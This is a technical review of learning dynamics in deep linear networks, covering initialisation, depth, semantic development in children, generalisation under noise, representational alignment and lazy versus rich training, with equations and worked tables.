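The number of steps levels off, as the 2014 paper claims. But the extra cost of depth is proportional to 1/u0, and "finite" can still mean a lot. From a start of 0.001, the infinitely deep network needs about 145 times as many steps as the one with two matrices. From 0.1 it needs fewer than five times as many. (Each step also takes more computation in a deeper network, which these counts leave out.)

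Saxe and colleagues tested the prediction on 50,000 training images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained linear networks of fifteen depths, from 3 to 100 layers of neurons (2 to 99 weight matrices), with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. For each depth they tried twenty learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ and kept the one that trained fastest. Training counted as finished when the error fell below a fixed threshold close to the best that a linear network can do. The number of steps levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/L. These results support the argument about step size. However, all the networks started from aligned weights with u0 = 0.001, and the experiment does not show how to find such weights without first solving the task.

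### Orthogonal weights and dynamical isometry

Useful initial weights must make every mode's strength close to 1, however many matrices the network has. The usual method at the time, which Glorot and Bengio proposed in 2010, draws each weight independently at random, with a standard deviation that depends on the layer's width. For a layer with N inputs and N outputs, the standard deviation is 1/√N. Such a matrix preserves the squared length of a vector on average, so signals should neither explode nor die out as they pass through the network.

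A large Gaussian matrix of this kind preserves length on average, but it stretches some directions to almost twice their length and shrinks others almost to zero. Multiplying many such matrices compounds the differences. Saxe and colleagues computed the singular values of these products for N = 1,000 and found that, as the number of matrices grew, most singular values became vanishingly small and a few became very large. The product still preserves length on average because the few large values offset the many small ones. Along most directions, the network therefore starts near zero, where the depth equation predicts slow learning, and error signals travelling back to the early layers shrink in the same way.

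An orthogonal matrix avoids this because it only rotates or reflects, so all its singular values are 1. A product of any number of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. On MNIST, learning time grew with depth when networks started from scaled random weights, but not when they started from random orthogonal weights. The evidence for random orthogonal weights is experimental because the exact solution does not cover them. They give every direction a strength of 1 but usually send the task's input directions to the wrong outputs, so the modes still compete. The advantage was modest at about six layers, a depth then common in large applications.

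For nonlinear networks, Saxe and colleagues proposed the same requirement in terms of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. As many of its singular values as possible should lie in a narrow range around a constant, a condition they called dynamical isometry. They examined untrained tanh networks with 100 layers of 1,000 units and orthogonal weights multiplied by a gain g. With g below 1, signals faded and the singular values became tiny. With g above 1, amplification and saturation together made the singular values uneven, though only mildly so at g = 1.1. At g = 1, a substantial fraction stayed within a limited range. Because the networks were untrained, these results show that gradients can get through at the start, not how fast the networks then learn.

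### When pretraining helps

Researchers could also obtain good starting weights from the data through greedy layer-wise pretraining. Each layer first learns to reproduce its own input, and then the whole network trains on the actual task. (Today "pretraining" usually means training a large model on general data.) Saxe and colleagues worked out that, in a linear network, learning to reproduce the inputs aligns the first layer with the inputs' principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently, and brings the layer's strength along each one close to 1.

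This is an aligned start for the real task only if the task's input directions are the same principal components. For example, if two inputs have equal variance and a positive correlation, their principal components are the sum and the difference. The condition holds if the desired output is the sum. It fails if the desired output is the first input alone, because the task's input direction is then a mixture of the sum and the difference. One can test the condition on any data set by writing the input correlation matrix C in the basis of the task's input directions and checking whether the result is nearly diagonal.

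On MNIST it was nearly diagonal. A pretrained linear network with four weight matrices also learned faster than one that started from Gaussian weights with standard deviation 0.01, even counting pretraining time. This was a weak baseline, because the depth equation predicts slow learning from small initial weights. The comparison that included scaled random weights is more informative, and in it pretraining matched orthogonal weights at every depth.

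By 2014 pretraining was already losing its importance. The paper's review notes that several groups had reached excellent results from carefully scaled random weights, and that pretraining's remaining reliable benefit was faster convergence. In *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) credited two other techniques with easing vanishing and exploding gradients: batch normalisation, which rescales the activity of units during training, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Scaled random weights remained among the most common choices for initialisation.

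Residual networks nevertheless use an idea similar to orthogonal starts. In a linear network, a residual connection amounts to starting each weight matrix near the identity, which is orthogonal. Arora and colleagues compared such starts with small random ones in linear networks with a single output. With four matrices and random weights of standard deviation 0.01, the loss began to fall visibly only after about 65,000 steps, and with eight matrices it had not moved after 100,000. Both networks improved immediately when their weights started near the identity. According to the formula for the wait, if every weight starts at 0.01, the wait is 5,000 τ/s with four matrices and about 170 billion τ/s with eight.

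### Shamir's exponential times

Shamir studied networks with one unit per layer, so the end-to-end matrix is a product of L numbers. If each number is initially drawn from a typical distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which is the scaled random initialization for width 1, gradient descent is overwhelmingly likely to need a number of steps that grows exponentially with L. The theorem covers a broad class of losses, including squared error with a target of −1, and holds even for very large learning rates.

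Learning is this slow because the product of the weights starts out tiny. Its square averages 1 only because of rare large values. For Gaussian weights and L layers, the product's typical size is about e^(−0.64L), which is 0.002 for ten layers and 10⁻¹⁴ for fifty. Each weight's gradient contains the product of all the other weights, so it is exponentially small too. Most of the proof shows that the gradient stays that small throughout a neighbourhood of the starting point, so descent needs exponentially many steps just to leave that neighbourhood.

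This does not contradict the 2014 claim, which applies when u0 is fixed as L grows. In Shamir's setting u0 shrinks exponentially with L, so a delay proportional to 1/u0 grows exponentially. The 2014 paper made the same point about wide Gaussian networks when it recommended orthogonal weights instead. Shamir notes that this recommendation has a flaw in one dimension, where the only orthogonal "matrices" are 1 and −1. If their product has the wrong sign, gradient descent with small steps may never reach the target.

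A second theorem by Shamir covers the wrong sign more generally and shows that a good starting strength does not help. All the weights start close to 1, with a product of moderate size, but the target is negative. The weights shrink together, and once they are somewhat below 1, their product becomes exponentially small. For example, the product of fifty weights of 0.75 is less than one in a million. Training is then very slow until one weight crosses zero. Saxe and colleagues' solution does not cover this case because its modes start with the correct sign.

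In one dimension, the product of the weights must pass through zero to change sign, but in wider networks the product is a matrix and can go around the zero matrix. Shamir trained networks of 2 to 8 matrices, each 25 × 25, to make their product equal the negative identity, with up to a billion steps per run. Training time grew exponentially with the number of matrices when the initial weights were scaled Gaussian or were near the identity with very little noise, but not when they were near the identity with more noise. Shamir also tried other objectives and concluded that exponential times are not particularly common in wider networks. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee of fast training for deep linear networks, but they do not show that training is usually slow.

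### What adjacent layers conserve

So far, the calculations have assumed equal numbers in every layer. Real starting weights are unequal, and gradient flow preserves a matrix that measures by how much. The derivation works for any differentiable loss ℓ of the end-to-end matrix W = W_L…W₁. Let G be the gradient of ℓ with respect to W. With time measured so that τ = 1, the chain rule gives

dWⱼ/dt = −(W_L…Wⱼ₊₁)ᵀ G (Wⱼ₋₁…W₁)ᵀ

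Multiply this equation by Wⱼᵀ on the right, and multiply the corresponding equation for Wⱼ₊₁ by Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ on the left. Both right-hand sides become −(W_L…Wⱼ₊₁)ᵀ G (Wⱼ…W₁)ᵀ, so the left-hand sides must be equal as well. Adding each side to its own transpose turns them into derivatives of products, and therefore

d/dt (Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ) = 0

This extends Fukumizu's conserved matrix from networks with one hidden layer and squared error to networks of any depth with any such loss. Arora and colleagues proved the result for fully linear networks. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, showed that it holds for any two adjacent weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, whatever the rest of the network contains.

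Du and colleagues also found a weaker law for ReLU units. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant. For example, if a unit has incoming weights 0.3 and 0.4 and one outgoing weight of 0.1, the difference is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. If the outgoing weight grows to 2, the squared incoming weights must add up to 4.24. A unit that starts small therefore can't end up with huge weights on one side and tiny ones on the other. Summing over all units shows that the difference between the total squared weights of adjacent layers also stays constant, including in convolutional networks.

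The law holds only approximately when gradient descent takes finite steps. For two numbers a and b with error e = s − ab, one step multiplies a² − b² by exactly (1 − η²e²). With η = 0.01 and e = 1, the difference shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step. For factorising a matrix into two, Du and colleagues proved that the imbalance stays small if the step sizes decrease fast enough, and that gradient descent then converges to a global optimum.

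### A closed equation for the end-to-end matrix

If the conserved matrices are all zero, the weights are balanced, and balance determines a great deal. Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ implies that the output directions of each matrix are the input directions of the next, with the same singular values. The inner rotations then cancel in the product, and each layer's singular values are the L-th roots of those of W. One can therefore replace every partial product in the equation for dW/dt by a power of W itself:

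dW/dt = −Σⱼ (WWᵀ)^((j−1)/L) G (WᵀW)^((L−j)/L), with j running from 1 to L

The right-hand side contains only W, so the equation is closed, and one can follow the network's input-output map without knowing the individual layers. The widths of the hidden layers do not appear either, provided they are large enough not to limit what the network can compute. If W is aligned with the task, each of the L terms contributes u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u) for a mode of strength u, and together they add up to the depth equation. The end-to-end equation also holds for unaligned W, correlated inputs and other losses.

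Arora and colleagues interpret the powers of W as a preconditioner, a factor that speeds up descent in some directions and slows it in others. If L = 2 and W has singular values 1 and 0.01, descent runs at twice its normal speed along the strong mode and 0.02 times its normal speed along the weak one. With L = 3, the factors are 3 and about 0.006. Since training usually starts near zero, the strong directions are those in which W has already moved, and Cohen and Razin compare the effect to momentum. The effect also underlies the bias towards low-rank solutions, which a later section covers. Arora and colleagues proved that, for networks with one output and more than two matrices, the preconditioned gradient is not the gradient of any function, so in general no penalty term added to the loss can reproduce the effect.

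Without exact balance, the product alone usually does not determine how it changes. The pairs a = b = 0.1 and a = 1, b = 0.01 both have the product 0.01, but the second product grows about 50 times as fast because its rate is proportional to a² + b². With single numbers, the product still follows a closed equation for each starting point, since the conserved difference a² − b² fixes a² + b² once the product is known. In *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, Tao (2026) asked when this remains possible for two matrices with a hidden layer wider than both the input and the output.

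Tao requires one equation that works for every smooth loss from a given start. For factors of full rank, such an equation exists for only two special families of starting weights, both of which lead to the same formula:

dW/dt = −[√(σ²I + WWᵀ) G + G √(σ²I + WᵀW)]

The number σ measures the imbalance, and σ = 0 gives the balanced equation for L = 2. Starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution have probability zero of falling into one of these families, unless the input and output are both single numbers. Tao's theorem covers only exact equations, not approximate ones. The balanced equation is often a good approximation when the starting weights are small, because the imbalance stays fixed while the weights grow. Arora and colleagues trained networks with two and three matrices from small random weights on a regression task with 128 inputs from chemical sensors, and the loss curves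 closely matched those predicted by the balanced equation.

### When depth speeds learning up

Arora and colleagues found that extra linear layers can speed up training, although the depth equation gives little reason to expect this. On the sensor data, two or three matrices learned considerably faster than one when the loss was the fourth power of the error, but slightly slower when it was the squared error. They chose the best learning rate for each network separately, so the gain did not come from a poorly chosen rate for the single matrix.

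Their explanation uses two weights, one with a much larger target than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the targets are 10 and 1, so the loss is ¼(w₁ − 10)⁴ + ¼(w₂ − 1)⁴. The curvature of this loss grows with the square of the error. If both weights start at zero, the error in w₁ is so large that training is stable only if the learning rate is below 0.02. At that rate w₂ can close at most 2 per cent of its gap per step, and this percentage falls as the gap shrinks. In a deep network with one output, the preconditioner multiplies the speed by the length of the weight vector w raised to the power 2 − 2/L. Once w₁ is near 10, this factor is about 10 for L = 2, so w₂ learns faster. Training stays stable because the curvature along w₁ has almost vanished by then. With squared error the curvature does not vanish, so the same speed-up would make w₁ unstable.

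On the sensor task, a network with three matrices and plain gradient descent beat a single matrix trained with AdaGrad or AdaDelta, two methods that adapt the learning rate during training. A single matrix trained with Adam, another such method, learned considerably faster than the deeper network with plain gradient descent, and training the deeper network with Adam was faster still. Arora and colleagues also replaced each fully connected layer of a small convolutional network for MNIST with two matrices in succession. This increased the number of parameters by 15 per cent without adding expressive power, and training sped up considerably. They expected mixed results for nonlinear networks in general.

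*Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) settled whether depth can also help with squared error by identifying a class of tasks where it does. In these tasks, the inputs have very many directions. When the directions are ranked by variance, the variance along the i-th falls as i^(−m) and the target map's weight along it falls as i^(−n). With a single matrix, the loss then falls as t^(−α), where α = (m + 2n − 1)/m. The task is difficult if α is below 1. In that case, much of the target lies along directions in which the inputs hardly vary, and the length of the learned weight vector keeps growing during training.

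That growth is what depth can exploit. Define a rescaled time T that runs faster than t by the preconditioner's factor, the length of w to the power 2 − 2/L. In terms of T the loss falls as T^(−α) at every depth, and the squared length of w grows as T^(1 − α). Converting back to ordinary time gives

loss ∝ t^(−αL/(1 + α(L − 1)))

For α = 0.4 the exponent is 0.40 with one matrix, 0.57 with two and 0.73 with four, and it approaches 1 as L increases. Cutting the loss to a tenth of its current value therefore multiplies the training time by about 316 with one matrix, 56 with two and 24 with four. For easy tasks, with α above 1, the length of w stops growing and the exponent is α at every depth. Bordelon and Pehlevan predicted in 2025 that depth would never change the exponent. Watanabe and colleagues trace this prediction to a relation that holds for two matrices but not for more.

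When the starting weights are small, time in this formula is measured from when the network leaves the neighbourhood of the origin. With three or more matrices, the delay before then grows as a power of the inverse starting scale, as in the depth equation. Ordinary starting weights avoid this delay and, for difficult tasks, eventually give the same exponents, but deeper networks need inputs with more dimensions before the predicted slope appears. In experiments on a regression task built from CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images, α was about 0.48 and the loss fell more steeply in deeper linear networks. ReLU networks showed the same tendency less clearly. The deeper ones reached a lower loss late in training when α was 0.6, but had no consistent advantage when it was 1.4.

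These exponents describe gradient flow. With finite steps, the learning rate also matters. As w grows, the curvature of the loss grows by the same factor that speeds up learning. If the learning rate stays at a fixed fraction of the stability limit, it must shrink by that factor, and the number of steps then grows in proportion to T, whose exponent is α at every depth. The advantage in steps therefore requires a learning rate well below the limit for most of training. Watanabe and colleagues leave training with finite steps to future work.

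## Applying the solution to child development and to generalisation, 2017 to 2019

Because a network learns strong modes before weak ones, a half-trained network differs from a finished one in a predictable way. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers used this fact in two ways. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli treated the half-trained network as a model of a child who is still learning what things are and what properties they have. Two other papers dealt with noisy training data, where the weak modes are mostly noise and a half-trained network can generalise better than a finished one. In *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, Saxe (2019) describes a range of human learning that runs from simple perceptual tasks, such as spotting tiny visual shifts, to children's semantic development at the high-level end.

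### Four items and seven properties

Saxe and colleagues illustrate their theory with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Only the canary flies, only the salmon swims, only the oak has bark and only the rose has petals. The network has one input unit per item and one output unit per property, and it learns to predict the properties from the item. The inputs are therefore whitened, and the input-output correlation matrix M is a table of 1s and 0s showing which item has which property.

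We can find the modes by counting shared properties. The matrix MᵀM has a row and a column for each item, and each entry is the number of properties that two items have in common. This is 3 for an item with itself, 2 for two animals or two plants, and 1 for an animal and a plant. Multiplying MᵀM by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives the same vector times 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For (1, 1, −1, −1), which contrasts animals with plants, the factor is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For a contrast within one pair, such as (1, −1, 0, 0), it is 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values of M are the square roots of these factors, and the 2014 solution turns them into learning times. With τ = 1 and u0 = 0.001:

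| What the mode represents | Strength | Half-learning |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animal against plant | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45 |

(In their own simulation, Saxe and colleagues multiply M by a constant and start from 0.0001, which changes the times but not the order.)

A network that has learned only the strongest mode gives every item the average properties of all four items: 1 for growing, 0.5 for moving, 0.5 for having roots and 0.25 for flying. Once it has learned the second mode, it gives both animals the average of their properties, including 1 for moving and 0.5 for flying. It separates the canary from the salmon last. Developmental psychologists have long reported that children also generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, with periods of little change followed by abrupt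 reorganisation.

A network without a hidden layer has no such stages, because it learns all four modes at the same rate.

### Temporary false beliefs

Children sometimes hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, for example that worms have bones. A child who only accumulated observed facts one by one should not make such mistakes. The four-item network makes them because each mode changes many outputs at once. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the learned fractions of the shared mode, the animal-plant mode and the canary-salmon mode, its output for "the salmon flies" is

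¼f₁ + ¼f₂ − ½f₃

The three terms cancel when learning is complete. Before then the negative term lags behind, because it belongs to the weakest mode.

| Time t | Canary flies | Salmon flies | Oak flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 2.6 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 3.5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The salmon's output for flying peaks at about 0.38 near t = 2.6, although no training example shows a flying salmon. Even the oak's briefly reaches 0.15. The total loss falls throughout, as it must under gradient flow. Learning the animal-plant mode corrects the outputs for moving and having roots on all four items, and this outweighs the new error on the salmon.

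Saxe and colleagues prove that a network without a hidden layer can't develop this false belief. Each of its outputs moves steadily from its starting value to its final one, so if the weights start at zero, the output for whether a salmon can fly stays at zero. In the network with a hidden layer, the false belief lasts roughly as long as the gap between the learning times of the two modes involved. For a mode of strength s and a slightly weaker one of strength s − Δ, that gap is about τΔ ln(s/ε)/s², where ε is the small starting strength.

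### Generalising from a new fact

The hidden layer also determines how the network extends a new fact to other items. Suppose it learns that the canary has some new property x by changing only the weights from the hidden units to a new output unit. If hᵢ is the hidden activity for item i, the new unit's output for another item j is hⱼ·hᵢ/|hᵢ|², so property x spreads to items whose hidden activity resembles the canary's. In the example, this gives:

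| When the network learns the new fact | Salmon has x | Oak has x |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| t = 2.6 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| End of training | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Early in training, the network extends the property to almost everything. Later it extends it mainly to other animals, and finally only weakly to any other item. Young children also extend new properties to distantly related things, and older children are more selective.

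Saxe and colleagues use the same modes to define how typical an item is of a category. For data generated by a binary tree, each mode corresponds to one distinction, such as birds against fish, and an item's typicality is the size of its entry in the mode's input direction. More typical items produce larger outputs along that mode. This fits experiments in which people are quicker to confirm that a sparrow is a bird than to confirm that a penguin is.

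### How far the comparison with children goes

The match with human development is qualitative. Saxe and colleagues compare the order and shape of changes with published findings, but they do not fit a learning curve from any child, and the model provides no way to convert τ into months. As part of their evidence, they plot the hidden activity from the exact solution in two dimensions beside a similar plot from an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network. The items branch apart in the same order in both plots.

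The data are also idealised, and the results depend on which properties the modeller includes. In an example in the supplement, the canary and the rose share one more property, such as being brightly coloured. The strengths of the four modes become about 2.86, 1.73, 1.36 and 1. The third mode now separates bright items from dull ones, so it groups the salmon with the oak even though the salmon's properties have not changed.

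People learn and use names at an intermediate level, such as "bird", more readily than "animal" or "robin". The tree data do not explain this, because their strongest modes are always at the broadest level. Saxe and colleagues show that an intermediate level can have the strongest modes if items in different categories at that level tend to have opposite properties. They also note that naming studies usually involve older people than studies of early categories do, so the two findings need not conflict. Since suitable data can produce either order, the theory makes a firm prediction only if researchers have measured the statistics of what children actually encounter.

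Whitened inputs are another simplification, because they make a canary look no more like a salmon than like an oak. Saxe and colleagues say that their inputs represent a late stage of processing. They point to the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus thought to make similar input patterns more distinct. They also consider a case with correlated inputs, in which a network must report the difference between the two sides of a rectangle. When the sides tend to have similar lengths, the difference varies little and the network learns it more slowly.

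Saxe and colleagues defend using such a simple model mainly on the grounds that it can be solved exactly. Earlier simulations with nonlinear networks had already reproduced many of these findings, but they used small hand-made data sets, and it was unclear what in the data caused the results. The exact solution shows that the order of learning depends on the singular values and the false beliefs depend on the gaps between them. It also shows that neither requires nonlinear units or a built-in list of possible structures, such as trees or rings. This is a good argument about what is sufficient to produce the findings, but weaker evidence about what happens in children, since other mechanisms could produce the same order. Saxe and colleagues accept that their model can "barely scratch the surface" of semantic cognition, and they list context-dependent computation and reasoning about causes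 among its omissions.

### Noise as weak modes

So far, every mode has reflected real structure in the data. When the desired outputs contain random errors, M is the true map plus a noise matrix, which has singular values of its own. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, derived how the training and test error of deep linear networks change over time in this case. Fukumizu had already shown in the 1990s that such networks can overtrain. The new theory expresses test error in terms of the strengths of the true modes relative to the noise, the number of examples, and the network's size and starting weights.

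Take a task with 100 one-hot inputs and 100 outputs, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry of M. By random-matrix theory, the singular values of the noise alone spread between 0 and about 2. A true mode of strength s greater than 1 appears in the noisy data with strength s + 1/s. Its directions are also slightly wrong, and the overlap between the noisy mode and the true one is 1 − 1/s², where 1 would mean a perfect match. (These formulas are exact in the limit of large square matrices.) With τ = 1 and u0 = 0.001 again:

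| Mode | Strength in the noisy data | Overlap with the true mode | Half-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mode, s = 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| True mode, s = 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| True mode, s = 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 1.87 |
| Strongest noise mode | 2.00 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Median noise mode | 0.81 | 0 | 4.14 |

A true mode weaker than 1 disappears among the noise modes, and no choice of stopping time can recover it.

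Stopping early therefore works as a filter on modes. For whitened inputs, the error on new examples depends on the squared distance between the network's map and the true one. If the true map has a single mode of strength s, and u₁ is the learned strength of its noisy version, this distance is

(sum of all uᵢ²) − 2s(1 − 1/s²)u₁ + s²

For s = 3, the error starts at 9, falls to about 2.1 near t = 1.4, and returns to 9 by t = 2, when the strongest noise modes have begun to rise. It ends at 100. The error stays below its starting value only briefly because the strongest noise mode, at 2.00, is not much weaker than the true one, at 3.33.

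A network without a hidden layer gains almost nothing from early stopping on this task. It learns signal and noise at the same rate, and the squared distance never falls below about 8.3.

The filter also explains why a large network need not generalise badly. A wider hidden layer lets the network learn more noise modes, but it learns them late in training. Lampinen and Ganguli conclude that the test error at the best stopping time depends mainly on the task's structure, not on the network's size.

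Saxe and colleagues use the same kind of threshold to define when a category is coherent enough to learn. Suppose that k items in a category each have m characteristic features with probability p, and that all other item-feature pairs occur with probability q. With N items and F features in total, the coherence of the category is

(p − q)²/[q(1 − q)] × km/√(NF)

The learned modes have no overlap with the category when its coherence is below 1. A category of 40 items and 40 features among 1,000 items and 1,600 features has a coherence of 1.26 if the first factor is 1. Saxe and colleagues say that a network can easily learn a category of this size, but their formula gives a correlation of only about 0.48 between the learned item direction and the true one. The network would therefore detect the category but blur its boundaries.

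### When a related task helps

A second task can lift a weak mode above the noise. Suppose one network learns tasks A and B from the same inputs, with separate output units for each. If both tasks depend on the same input direction, with strengths 0.9 and 2, they form one mode of strength √(0.9² + 2²) ≈ 2.19. With 100 noisy outputs per task, as above, the threshold for recovering a mode rises from 1 to about 1.19 because there are twice as many noisy outputs. The combined mode is well above this threshold, so the network can learn something about task A that it could not have learned from task A alone.

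If the two input directions are perpendicular, the modes do not combine. Task A stays at 0.9, still below the threshold. Joint training would even hurt a task of strength 1.1, which clears the threshold when trained alone but not alongside an unrelated task. In their general theory, Lampinen and Ganguli likewise find that transfer depends on how noisy each task is and how well the two tasks' input features align. How the tasks map those features to outputs matters much less, since two tasks can share an input direction and have entirely different outputs.

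These results depend on stopping training early enough. If the hidden layer is wide enough, a network trained to the end fits the noisy data of both tasks exactly, so its outputs on task A are the same as if it had never been trained on task B.

### Too few examples

An analysis that assumes whitened inputs leaves out a common source of overtraining. In a finite sample, some input directions happen to vary very little, so the data barely constrain the weights along them. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky analysed this for networks with about as many weights as examples, or more, in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2020, first released in 2017).

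The basic effect already occurs without a hidden layer. Let δ be the sum of the squared inputs along one direction of the sample, and let R be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true weights divided by that of the noise in the outputs. If the weights start at zero and τ = 1, the expected squared error of the weight along that direction, relative to its size at the start, is

e^(−2δt) + (1 − e^(−δt))²/(Rδ)

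The first term is the signal the network has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has learned. Their sum is smallest at t = ln(1 + Rδ)/δ. For R = 5 and δ = 2, the best time is 1.2, when the error is 0.09. It rises only to 0.10 by the end of training, so overtraining hardly matters. For δ = 0.1 and the same R, the best time is 4.1, when the error is 0.67, but it later rises to 2. Stopping the whole network near t = 4 keeps the error along the first direction close to its minimum and avoids most of the later rise along the second.

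Very small values of δ are most common when the number of examples n is close to the number of input dimensions d. If each input component has variance 1/d, the smallest δ in a large sample is about (√(n/d) − 1)² for n above d. This is 1 when n = 4d, but only 0.002 when n = 1.1d. In a network trained to the end, the test error therefore peaks near n = d and falls on both sides, a pattern known as double descent.

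When there are fewer examples than dimensions, some directions have δ = 0. Training never changes the weights along these directions, so their starting values remain as error. Large starting weights therefore harm generalisation when data are limited, and Advani and colleagues find the same in deep linear networks.

For the deep case, Advani and colleagues reduced the equations much as Saxe and colleagues had done in 2014. When a network with one hidden layer and one output starts from small weights, its first weight matrix comes to have a single direction in the space of hidden units, so one vector and one number describe the whole network. They compared the reduced equations with full gradient descent from small random weights at several depths, and the curves of test error agreed closely. Early stopping helped about as much as it did in the network without a hidden layer. This is good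 evidence for the reduction, but the comparison covered only linear networks.

### Do two networks learn the same representation?

The 2019 paper also addressed a puzzle from neuroscience. Single neurons respond very differently in different brains, yet the pattern of which stimuli evoke similar activity is much the same across people, and between people and monkeys. Saxe and colleagues showed that two linear networks trained on the same data must have the same pattern of similarities if each solves the task with the smallest possible weights. Training from small random weights ends close to such a solution. In their simulations, pairs of networks that started with small weights ended with different individual units but nearly identical similarities, while pairs that started with large weights differed in both.

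They suggested that brains may likewise find nearly optimal solutions, which is speculative. The theory also makes the more specific prediction that the matrix of similarities between a network's outputs should be the square of the matrix for its hidden layer. In the four-item example, the animal-plant distinction is 1.73 times as strong as an individual one in the hidden layer and 3 times as strong in the outputs. Some brain data suggest such a relation, but in 2019 nobody had tested its exact form in detail.

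Two brains never learn from exactly the same data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, therefore trained identical networks on separate noisy samples of one task. They used the reduction of Advani and colleagues to calculate the correlation between what two such networks represent at the end of training. With R and n/d as before, it is

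R/[R + 1/(n/d − 1)] for n > d, and (n/d)R/[R + 1/(1 − n/d)] for n < d

The table compares this correlation with the test error for R = 5. The error is relative to that of a network that always outputs zero, and excludes noise in the test examples.

| Examples per input dimension, n/d | Correlation between two networks | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.90 |
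| 1.1 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The correlation falls to zero at n = d, where each network amplifies the noise in its own sample the most. But better alignment does not always mean better generalisation, since going from 0.5 to 0.7 examples per dimension makes the two networks more alike but slightly worse on new data.

Umar and Laio measured alignment by how well an item's nearest neighbours in one network predict its neighbours in the other. In linear networks, the measure depends only on this correlation. Simulations with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units matched the formula. In nonlinear networks, alignment also rose with data quality and was lowest near the point where the network could just fit its training set. The same pattern appeared in classification of real data, where wrong labels took the place of noise. Two learners therefore need clean or plentiful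 data, as well as small starting weights, to become alike. The formula describes only fully trained networks, and Umar and Laio leave open how alignment develops during training and whether early stopping would improve it.

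## Large or small starting weights: lazy and rich learning, 2018 to 2026

Most of the results so far concern networks that start from small weights, learn in stages and end with a hidden layer that reflects the task. With large starting weights, the same network can fit the same data while its hidden layer hardly changes, and its error falls in one smooth exponential decay. Researchers call this lazy learning, because the weights barely move and the network acts like its linear approximation around the starting weights. In rich learning, or feature learning, the hidden layer adapts to the task. A lazy network can use only the features that its starting weights provide, which affects how well it generalises.

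### The neural tangent kernel

The weights of a nonlinear network follow complicated paths, but its outputs obey a simple equation. Let f be the list of outputs on the training examples and y the list of targets, with the loss ½|f − y|². Gradient flow changes the weights at the rate −Σⱼ (fⱼ − yⱼ)∇fⱼ, where ∇fⱼ is the gradient of output j with respect to all the weights. The chain rule then gives

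df/dt = −K(f − y),  Kᵢⱼ = ∇fᵢ·∇fⱼ

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much training on example j changes the output for example i. For the two-weight network with output ab, the gradient is (b, a) and K is a² + b², which reproduces the 2014 equation for the strength of a mode.

The equation holds for any differentiable network, but K depends on the weights and normally changes as they do. If K stays constant, the solution is

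f(t) − y = e^(−Kt) (f(0) − y)

and the error along each eigenvector of K decays exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. Such a network still learns some patterns before others, but the starting kernel fixes their order before any target has played a role.

Jacot and colleagues proved that K becomes constant in very wide networks. They gave every weight a starting variance of 1 and divided the input to each unit by the square root of the width of the layer below. As the hidden layers grow, K approaches a fixed matrix that depends only on the inputs, the depth, the nonlinearity and the starting variances, and it stays fixed for any set length of training. The change in each hidden unit shrinks toward zero, but there are so many units that together they change the output.

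### Output scale instead of width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that width is not the real cause. A wide linear network with one input and one output shows why. Let its output be f = α Σ aₖbₖ, summed over m hidden units, where α is a fixed output factor. Suppose that the weights have a mean square of 1 and that the output starts at zero. The kernel is K = α² Σ(aₖ² + bₖ²), which starts at 2mα². Since each aₖ changes at the rate αbₖ(s − f), and each bₖ at the rate αaₖ(s − f), K grows at the rate 4α²f(s − f). Dividing this by df/dt = K(s − f) and integrating gives

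K(end)/K(start) = √(1 + s²/(mα)²)

Laziness therefore depends on the product mα. For s = 1:

| Hidden units m | Output factor α | Growth of K during training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41% |
| 100 | 1/√m = 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1/√m = 0.01 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 1/m = 0.01 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 1/m = 0.0001 | 41% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.005% |

Increasing the width m makes the network lazy only if α falls more slowly than 1/m, as it does in Jacot and colleagues' scaling. If α = 1/m, the network learns features even at infinite width. A network with only one hidden unit is lazy if α is large enough.

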